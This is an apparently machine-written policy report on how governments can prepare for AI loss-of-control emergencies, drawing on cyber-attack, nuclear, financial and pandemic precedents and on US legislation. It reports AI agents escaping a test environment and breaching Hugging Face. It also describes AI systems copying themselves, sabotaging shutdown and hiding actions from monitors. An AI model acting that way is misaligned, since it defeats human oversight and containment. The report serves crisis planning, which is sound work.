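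Developers can deliberately build something similar into the software that runs their agents, so that an agent stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue. That would be a sensible precaution, but it works only on copies that still run on the developer's software, and anyone who steals the weights can run them with other software.

The other worm, NotPetya, struck on 27 June 2017. It used the same Windows flaw but also took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could expose a network of patched ones. Unlike WannaCry, it had no domain name that someone could register to stop it. A White House assessment later put the damage at more than 10 billion dollars. NotPetya is a better guide than WannaCry to what an AI agent might do, because it had a second way in when the patch closed the first, though it was still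 limited to the methods programmed into it.

WannaCry also exposed failures in planning and communication. The UK's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyber-attack but had not tested it locally. Since the NHS had never rehearsed a national attack, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Some hospitals had lost their email or switched it off as a precaution, so staff used personal phones and WhatsApp.

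### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear operators judge an emergency by the state of the plant, whereas pandemic planners and security teams usually start from cases they have found. US reactors use four emergency classes, from "unusual event" through "alert" and "site area emergency" to "general emergency". Operators choose the class by checking a list of conditions they can observe in the control room, such as a loss of electrical power or the failure of barriers. Three barriers keep radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. If two have failed and the third has failed or may fail, the operator declares a general emergency.

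The operator has 15 minutes to declare the emergency once the instruments show that the conditions exist, and another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. In a general emergency, the operator also recommends how to protect the public, typically by evacuating or sheltering people within about two miles of the plant and farther out downwind. The operator can take all these steps before a detector in a nearby town picks up radiation.

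The United States adopted these classes after the accident at Three Mile Island, where officials made a bad decision because they misinterpreted a measurement. On 30 March 1979, the third day of the accident, a helicopter crew measured a high radiation level directly above the plant's exhaust stack. Federal officials mistook the figure for a ground-level reading outside the site and recommended an evacuation. The governor of Pennsylvania then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Around 140,000 people left the area.

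Acting early on plant conditions can do harm if the response has not been prepared. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. That evening, before any large release of radiation, the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave, and it extended the zone to 20 kilometres the next day. The early orders kept people away from the worst of the fallout. But the authorities had not prepared to move patients from nearby hospitals and nursing homes, and about 60 of them had died from complications of the evacuation by the end of the month.

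Emergency classes depend on engineers knowing which failures come before the harm and having instruments that detect them. An AI developer partly meets this condition on its own premises. Its barriers include the closed test environment, the filter on outgoing traffic, the limits on an agent's credentials and the monitoring system. A plan could, for example, classify the failure of one barrier as an alert, and the failure of all the barriers between an agent and the internet as a general emergency. In July 2026, if someone had noticed, such a rule would have applied as soon as OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, before they reached Hugging Face.

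The comparison weakens beyond that point. Engineers can calculate roughly how long a reactor core will last without cooling, but nobody can calculate what an escaped agent will do in the same number of hours. A reactor also stays in one place, where operators can read its instruments. Once copies of an agent are running on strangers' computers, responders have no such instruments and must go back to counting cases.

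These classes differ from the International Nuclear Event Scale, which rates accidents from 1 to 7 so that experts and the public can compare them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha recommends the scale as an example of a shared vocabulary that saves people from arguing about definitions during a crisis. It does that well, but Japan did not raise Fukushima to level 7 until 12 April 2011, a month after the evacuation. A government planning for AI incidents needs a shared vocabulary to describe them and separate classes to decide what to do.

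### Financial markets

US stock exchanges stop all trading in shares when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Regulators introduced the first version of these rules after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day. The present limits date from 2013.

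In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days. The index still finished 12% down on one of them, 16 March, so a halt doesn't prevent a loss, but it can give people time to check prices and correct their programs. The best evidence for this may be a much shorter pause on 6 May 2010, when automated selling sent US share prices plunging within minutes. The fall didn't trigger the market-wide limits, but a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in an important index contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

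For a trading halt to work, all trading has to pass through exchanges that can stop it, and the pause has to change what happens next, for example because buyers return. An accidental spiral among AI agents could meet both conditions. If purchasing agents at several companies keep reacting to one another's orders on the same platform, the platform can suspend them while people find the fault. But if nobody changes the agents' instructions during the pause, the spiral will probably start again.

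British governments borrowed the term "circuit breaker" for the short lockdowns of autumn 2020, and their experience shows that what happens after the pause matters. A pause does not make a virus less able to spread once restrictions end. Hallett notes that when restrictions in Northern Ireland lapsed for a week, cases rose by 25% that week. A short lockdown can still be worthwhile because it lowers the number of infections from which growth resumes and so, like any delay measure, gives governments more time.

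The stock-exchange model works even less well against an adversary, which can wait out the halt, stay below the limit, or trip the breaker on purpose. If a hospital's systems shut down automatically whenever an agent behaves suspiciously, an attacker can close the hospital by triggering that behavior. A breaker also can't halt an escaped copy on a private server, because the copy's activity doesn't pass through a central point like an exchange.

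The limits themselves are also hard to borrow. A share index is a single public number, with decades of records of how much it normally moves. Nobody has a comparable index for AI agents, although a cloud provider might watch how fast new accounts appear or how much data leaves a test environment. Badly chosen limits can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a system that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in. The regulator suspended the system after four days.

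### What transfers and what depends on the hazard

In all four fields, some measures, such as quarantine, patches and trading halts, act on the hazard itself. Others organise the people who respond. The organisational measures carry over much better because they depend on people and institutions. The NHS didn't know who was in charge during WannaCry, and three years later the UK's pandemic response had a similar problem at the top of government.

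The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which gives UK ministers a single source of scientific advice, was set up for short emergencies. During the Covid-19 pandemic it met 105 times over two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Between March and May 2020, after the government had created new ministerial groups, it was less clear how the scientists' advice reached them. Hallett recommends a consistent structure and reporting line from the outset. She also found that the group's work suffered because the government had not stated its objectives clearly. AI experts who advise a government in a crisis will also need a consistent reporting structure and clear objectives.

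Public communication carries over too, including its difficulties. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the "Stay At Home" campaign was very effective at getting people to comply, but that its simplicity may have discouraged some from leaving home for medical treatment. Different rules in the four nations then made it hard for people to know which ones applied to them. An order to disconnect AI systems could cause similar problems if it didn't say which systems hospitals should keep running.

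| Measure | Condition that makes it work | How far it carries over to AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Named lead | Everyone involved knows who decides | Almost whole. The lead needs deputies who can decide at any hour |
| Rehearsal | The people in the exercise are those who would respond | Almost whole. Exercises should include the loss of email and other normal channels |
| Agreed triggers | Responders can observe the trigger before most of the harm | Almost whole as a method, but the thresholds have to be new |
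| One public voice | People trust the source, and the advice covers the exceptions they need | Almost whole |
| Evidence logs | The records survive and nobody can alter them | Almost whole, if the logs are stored where the agent cannot reach them |
| Review | Investigators get the records, and somebody acts on the findings | Almost whole. Lessons have to come faster because models change within months |
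| Isolation | Responders know where the hazard is, and no copies exist elsewhere | Depends on the hazard. Good for agents on known servers, poor once copies have spread |
| Recall | Somebody can reach every copy | Depends on the hazard. Good for hosted models, useless for weights that the public has downloaded |
| Movement limits | The hazard has to pass points that the authorities control | Depends on the hazard. Networks and cloud accounts have such points, but private disks do not |
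| Shutdown | Someone controls the system and can stop it without doing greater harm | Depends on the hazard. Practical in one data centre, dangerous if essential services share the computers |

Rules for notifying other countries also belong among the measures that carry over well, although they raise legal questions of their own.

### The objection that AI adapts and copies itself

A critic could say that all these comparisons mislead. Unlike a reactor or a virus, an AI agent might study the emergency plan, follow the news and hide until officials relax. Copying it also takes little more than the computing time to run the copy. The UK's experience supports this objection. If officials went wrong by applying a plan for one respiratory virus to another, they have even less reason to trust a plan for viruses when they are dealing with software.

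The usual reply is that organisational measures do not depend on the hazard. People need to know who decides, whether the threat is a flood or a swarm of AI agents. The pandemic supports this. In addition to the failed influenza plan, Hallett found confusing emergency structures, too little leadership and a failure to learn from past exercises, all of which would have weakened the response to almost any disaster.

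Adaptation isn't unique to AI either. UK officials repeatedly identified a variant that could overcome immunity as the biggest strategic risk of the pandemic, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that they had no detailed plans for one. The Omicron variant then spread so widely that, despite the vaccines, the UK had over 30,000 deaths with the disease between late 2021 and the middle of 2022, according to the Inquiry. AI may well adapt faster and with more purpose than a virus. But planning a fallback in case a hazard adapts is an old idea, though governments have often neglected it, so the need for one isn't a reason to reject measures from other emergencies.

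The reply's weak point is speed. Suppose a government needs 12 hours to gather its ministers and agree on an order. A hazard that doubles every six hours quadruples in that time, while one that doubles every hour grows 4,096-fold. A committee with a clear leader, good advice and a well-rehearsed procedure could still decide far too late. So even an organisational measure must be able to produce a decision within the response window, which depends on the hazard. Where it can't, a more junior official needs the authority to act first and report afterwards.

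Mengesha also sees speed as a problem, and identifies two others. Other fields could set standard categories because a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak is fairly easy to recognise, whereas harm from general-purpose AI can cross from one field into another, for example when a cyber-attack disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. Those fields also built trust over decades, often after disasters that forced people to cooperate, while AI planners would have to build it in advance. These are good reasons to expect that organisational measures will take more work to set up for AI, but they don't suggest that a government could do without such measures.

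### Why nobody wants to pay for the response

Although these measures carry over well, few of them exist for AI. Mengesha argues that the reason is economic. An AI company that keeps a response team on standby, or agrees to slow down under certain conditions, bears the whole cost, while the benefit goes to everyone an incident would have harmed. Each company therefore has an incentive to leave the work to others. Companies also prefer not to commit publicly to a particular trigger, because vague promises leave managers more freedom and more bargaining power with regulators.

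Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites economic experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players could pay into a common fund to avert a catastrophe. When the players did not know how much money the fund needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood what was at stake. AI companies and governments are in a similar position, since they disagree about how much capability is dangerous and don't know what the others would do in a crisis.

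The argument is plausible, but Mengesha offers no figures on what companies or governments spend. It also explains companies' behaviour better than that of governments, which exist partly to pay for things that benefit everybody a little. Hallett's explanation for governments is simpler. Preparation costs money now for an event that may never happen, and politicians are tempted to deal with more immediate problems. So a company may need a legal duty or a financial reward before it pays for standby staff, while a government may need a budget that ministers can't easily divert in a quiet year.

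Mengesha proposes a registry of planned responses. A public authority would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would use. The authority would then look for gaps. It might find that a cloud provider plans to wait for a developer's request before stopping a job, while the developer assumes the provider will act without being asked. Companies with good plans could get access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

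Mengesha admits that some organisations would file plans they had no ability or intention to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these. A minimal registry would need little more than scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and the exercises. It would be cheap compared with the response capacity it describes, such as engineers on call at night and spare computers for hospitals, which somebody would still have to fund.

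## Preparing response capabilities and exercises

Officials have to pay for standby engineers and spare computers before they know which incident will come, and their budget won't cover everything the government might need. They can rank possible incidents by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. The alternative is capability-based planning, in which officials work out what the government would have to do in each of a wide range of incidents, then give priority to the response capabilities that many of them require. Defence planners have used this method since at least the early 2000s.

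### The UK's risk assessment

The UK government ranks risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and scores its impact and likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register sets out a likelihood scale from 1 to 5. Each step up means the scenario is about five times as likely, and a 5 means a chance above 25%.

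This works for floods because departments have long records of them. AI experts disagree far more about likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some put the chance of a particular AI emergency in the next five years at 0.02% and others at 20%. The same event could then score anything from 1 to 4. If it would do £100 billion of damage, the expected damage is between £20 million and £20 billion, a range too wide to help a minister decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

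Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, also criticise the assessment for excluding emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. However, under the 2023 method, the two-year horizon applied only to malicious risks such as terrorism, and departments looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), gives the current horizon as "two to five years". Neither limit is a good reason to leave AI out now, since control incidents are already happening and some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above the likelihood threshold. The method's need for a likelihood figure at all is a bigger problem than either limit.

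The government also separates acute risks, which may need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which erode the economy or national security over time. It handles chronic risks mostly by changing policy. The 2023 register stated that AI had implications for both kinds of risk. The UK Government's later *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists AI as one of 26 risks.

In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government has therefore at least considered the possibility, but a risk register doesn't set out how to respond. Another question asked how the government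 coordinates its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, described the AI Security Institute's research and a consortium distributing up to £27 million in research funding. He named no response plan or exercise, though the government may have some that it doesn't publish.

A better defence of the National Risk Register is that the Cabinet Office intends it as a basis for planning for consequences that many risks share, not as a complete list of risks. According to Defence Online (2026), the 2026 edition has seven new risks, including cyber-attacks on water infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. A hospital that loses its computers needs much the same help whether a faulty update or an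 AI agent caused the failure.

This defence works for mitigation, which deals with consequences, but less well for containment and delay. A government that has planned for a general loss of computers still won't know how to find copies of an escaped model or get a cloud provider to stop them.

The UK assesses its response capabilities as well as its risks. In the National Capabilities Assessment, officials review 23 capabilities against worst-case planning assumptions, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged their conclusions for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues regard the assessment as the only current UK route to preparing for an acute AI emergency, but they argue that it lacks AI scenarios to test the capabilities against.

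### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues build such a set from four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, they choose three questions with two possible answers. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves. The answers give eight possible combinations per class, and they look for a scenario to fit each one, preferring the more severe if several fit. Four classes should therefore produce 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues give the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

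The fixed questions are meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most at the time. In the 2000s, the US government derived its list of capabilities from 15 National Planning Scenarios, and the list was skewed because 12 of the scenarios were related to terrorism. Choosing the questions also introduces bias, but outsiders can see the choice and dispute it.

In this method, a capability is a function, such as "cut off", applied to a target, such as computing power, a model or a deployed service. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 such pairs. For each pair in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then gives two scores.

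| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation? |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it? |
| Effectiveness | From 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
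| Side effects | From 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk) |

A "no" on deployability doesn't rule a capability out. It means that the government has to build the capability before the crisis.

### Rating one capability by hand

One response capability is cutting off computing power, which here means getting cloud providers to stop particular jobs and secure the disks. In an invented scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto servers rented from three providers in two countries. The developer notices after 6 hours and alerts the government. After 12 hours, the providers have identified the accounts involved. After 48 hours, copies begin to appear on private machines.

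The rater first looks for the earliest time the government could use the capability. At the start, nobody knows about the escape. At 6 hours the government knows, but the providers can't yet tell which jobs to stop. At 12 hours they can, so the rater judges the capability as if the government used it then.

The capability is clearly applicable. Its effectiveness is probably 2 because, under the method, raters assume that any earlier capability it depends on is missing, such as the government's own means of searching for copies. The providers would stop the copies they had found but might miss others. The capability is necessary because the developer cannot recall the copies and only the providers can switch off their servers. Side effects also get a 2, because a hospital may be using the same machines.

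To judge deployability, the rater looks at the last moment before delay makes the result worse, shortly before 48 hours. By then, an unprepared government would have to find the right engineers at three companies and settle its authority in two countries. It probably couldn't, so the rater answers no on deployability.

A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities. Mengesha and colleagues compare five, each of which reflects a different attitude to risk.

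| Rule | What the capability must satisfy | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Counts |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Does not count |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | Does not count |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Counts |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival | Does not count, if this scenario is less severe |

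The rater repeats the exercise for every scenario, and the capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule. If it met the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios, it would score 0.5. Because the scales are so coarse, one judgement can change which rules the capability meets. A rater who trusted the providers to find every copy would rate its effectiveness 3, and the capability would then count as decisive too.

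### What the pilot found

The team has so far rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scored 0.04 and cutting off deployed systems scored 0.32, the highest score. By these ratings, coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one, which is plausible and fits the earlier finding that organisational measures carry over well from other emergencies.

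In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If that is right, a partial set may be of very little use. Even if a government had all 12, and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they would all work is 0.9^12, or about 28%. The team also judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need advance preparation.

But the pilot is much too small to establish any of this. The researchers did the rating themselves, and the figure of 12 comes from the most demanding scenarios. Calling a capability "indispensable" is a rater's opinion, since no government has tried such a response without one. The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all five require an effectiveness of at least 2, so a capability that raters consider broadly useful will tend to do well under most of them. Mengesha and colleagues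 call the numbers illustrative and estimate that a full set of ratings would take thousands of judgements.

The method only partly avoids the problem of likelihood. Every scenario counts equally, so adding five more cyber scenarios would raise the score of every capability that is useful against cyber-attacks. The method also doesn't show how much to spend on a capability or when to use it. A government could sensibly use it to draw up the list of capabilities, then choose from them using rough likelihoods and costs.

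Two of the recommendations take so little effort that a government can adopt them without waiting for better ratings. It can name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which people at AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators its officials already know well enough to call.

### Published response plans

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) identifies gaps in the US federal government's preparedness for three scenarios: an AI that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign power that steals model weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its recommendations include a hotline staffed by AI experts, inspectors inside AI companies, agreed triggers and regular drills.

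Their paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it is broader than many later plans because it covers misuse as well as loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues are therefore wrong to say it goes deep on one class of threat. Its main gap is that none of its ten recommendations explains how to stop a system that has already escaped.

In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues cover the response in more detail, from detection through escalation to containment, but only for loss of control. They found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They want developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures but call for more research into what those measures should be, so an official on duty during an incident would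 still need a procedure to follow.

In a 2025 report published by Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control. They found that some include failures that already occur, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent systems. Agencies using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether an emergency had begun. Stix and colleagues instead propose three grades, called deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They also analyse how society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" over the long term. The report is useful for prevention and for establishing a shared vocabulary, but its grades don't specify response steps, such as which server to disconnect.

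A planner who combined all three would have common terms, a list of gaps and a good case for drills, but would still have to write the procedures.

### What exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, an organiser describes an emergency in stages, and the people who would respond to it sit together and explain what they would do. This tests whether they know who decides, whom to call and what information they need. But finding out whether a cloud provider's engineers can stop a computing job at night requires a live test, in which someone actually stops one.

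The largest published set of AI exercises is RAND's *Infinite Potential* series of scenario games. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. In an earlier game about an AI insurgency, players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber-attacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan made before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

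In another scenario, China exploited American anger over AI and lost jobs, first with propaganda and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games in which players, some of them former federal officials, struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. The players also expected state and local officials to face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

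Time also shaped what players recommended in a game about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. An organiser could run the same scenario twice, giving players three hours to respond and then three days, to see which decisions change.

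These games are useful for learning what experienced people think is missing. They are weaker evidence about what would work, because RAND wrote the scenarios and nobody had to carry out a decision. Players who face a crisis without a plan can also be expected to say afterwards that they wanted one.

Exercise PEGASUS, a UK pandemic rehearsal, brought together government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days, and also involved businesses and charities. The Cabinet Office calls it the largest pandemic exercise in UK history and says its initial findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. An AI exercise of that kind would have to include developers and cloud providers as full participants, since they would carry out much of the response.

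AI companies have been rehearsing too, partly for the public and political backlash that could follow a catastrophic AI event. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for this backlash and thought the event would most likely be a cyber-attack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence any laws that followed.

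OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may also rehearse the technical response, but preparing for hearings in Congress doesn't show that they can shut down an escaped agent. A government that wants to know whether they can should ask to take part in a live test.

### Telling a useful exercise from a show

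An exercise is useful if participants can fail it and the organisers can tell where the response failed. In a hypothetical example, the response window for an escaped agent is 12 hours. The organisers ask officials, without warning at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, to have a harmless test job stopped at three cloud providers. It takes 5 hours to reach the right engineers, 4 hours to approve the request and 6 hours to find and stop the jobs. The total is 15 hours, so the response would have come 3 hours too late. If an up-to-date list of night contacts cut the first step to an hour, the total would fall to 11 hours. Organisers need to time each step to know which one to fix.

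Who takes part in an exercise matters as much as time pressure. Ministers often send deputies, and companies may send public affairs staff, who won't make the decisions or stop computing jobs in a real incident. Organisers should also remove something participants rely on partway through, such as the only official who knows the procedure. A scenario that requires only what participants already have will make them look ready even if they aren't.

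Outside scrutiny helps because an organisation has reasons to be generous when it assesses its own exercise. The Cabinet Office has developed a programme of independent panels to examine plans for the most serious crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025. Publishing exercise results in full could reveal weaknesses to an attacker, so the government might show a panel all the results and publish only the problems it has promised to fix, with deadlines.

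The best evidence that an exercise was serious is that the same people are faster when they repeat it months later, for example finishing a step in one hour that first took five. AI exercises probably need repeating more often than most, because a new model may spread faster than the one in the last scenario, and the engineer who served as the contact may have changed jobs.

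## Who has the power to order a response

Even if an official can reach an engineer during an incident, the engineer may refuse to stop a customer's job, because stopping it could break a contract and an official's request gives the engineer no legal protection. If the company won't cooperate voluntarily, the official needs a law that authorizes someone to order the job stopped.

In responding to an incident, officials may need to order a developer to hand over logs and test results, restrict a model, or stop a training run. They may also need to order a cloud provider to stop a computing job, or a telecoms company to disconnect a network. A law that authorises one of these orders often doesn't authorise the others.

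| Order | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over information | Prosecutors and regulators, within their own investigations | The European Commission, from providers of general-purpose models | Police and regulators, within their existing remits | Regulators, from providers of generative AI services |
| Restrict a model | The Commerce Department, for foreign users, through export controls | The Commission, once the model is on the EU market | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Regulators, which can suspend a public service |
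| Stop a training run | Nobody has a clear power | Nobody has a clear power at EU level | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Governments, through general emergency powers |
| Stop a computing job | A judge, if the job is part of a crime | National cybersecurity authorities, which can instruct cloud providers | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Governments, through general emergency powers |
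| Disconnect a network | The president, in war or under threat of war | National governments, under their own laws | Ministers, through the telecoms regulator | The State Council, which can approve limits in a particular area |

Most of these powers come from laws with other purposes, and courts have barely tested how far they apply to AI.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

In early December 2026, no US law expressly allowed an official to shut down a frontier model in an emergency. The government relied mainly on voluntary agreement from developers. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord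 on Super Intelligence, a single page of promises about internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The president described this as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also consider how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's own task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions and serves as the department's contact with Clayton's group.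 Neither body gives its members new power over companies.

Officials can still get a lot done by asking. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said "we immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent a repeat. Companies that want the government's goodwill have good reason to follow such instructions. But without a law behind the instruction, a company may not comply when the government needs it most, for instance if complying would mean switching off its main product for a month. The article also says the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting.

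To compel a company, a president would have to adapt an older law. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions during a national emergency, but only if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. It is therefore poorly suited to an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California.

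Judges can also authorize a response by issuing a warrant. In 2021, the FBI obtained one to delete hackers' code from hundreds of private email servers without first asking the owners. A similar warrant might allow it to delete copies of an AI agent from hijacked machines in the United States. However, prosecutors would have to show probable cause that somebody had committed a crime, and it isn't clear whose crime it would be if the agent had acted without instructions.

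It is also unclear who would be in charge. For major cyber incidents, a 2016 presidential directive assigned investigation to the Justice Department, help for victims to Homeland Security, and intelligence support to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. None of these roles covers dealing with the developer, which is the job specific to an AI incident.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a response, and would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely.

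The bill has a cost test and a revenue test. It applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company if the company offers such a system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

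- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

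Once the department has determined that one of these has occurred and has consulted the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, it can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the department considers the request. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

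The list of incidents allows the department to act fairly early, because three of the four kinds require no harm. But all four concern the system's own behaviour. If a spy stole a model's weights and the model itself behaved as intended, the department could not issue an order. If someone used the model to develop a pathogen, the department probably could not issue an order until people had died, and then only if the model's part counted as unintended conduct.

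The penalty may also be too small. Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year from its models, or about $82 million a day. Defying a shutdown order would cost it at most a quarter of the revenue it kept by staying open, though its managers would also have to consider lawsuits and their reputations. Another clause excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty report, but a company could claim the same excuse for a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency.

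### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether the bill would cover a similar incident as an open question, and as written it might well not.

The first difficulty is which model the government would name. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model the company had not released. The unreleased model had no outside customers and no revenue, so it would not have brought OpenAI under the bill. The GPT model might have, if customers were already using it, but the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If regulators applied the test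 to each model separately, a model released in early 2026 would have had no 2025 revenue and could not bring the company under the bill until 2027. If they treated all of a company's models as one technology, OpenAI would presumably have met the test. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

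The exclusion for tests is harder to get around. An event counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's systems had left any such environment. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that this definition doesn't apply to "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. Since a petition would not suspend the order, the department could act before the dispute was resolved, but only if its own lawyers were confident enough to let it.

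This is a serious gap, because developers often test their most capable models before anyone outside can use them. The sponsors could close it with two small changes: covering models that a company uses only internally, and ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches an outside computer without permission.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A second bill from the same day, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, already covers internal models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's deployment, internal use or development, including a training run. The power applies to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has started to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations.

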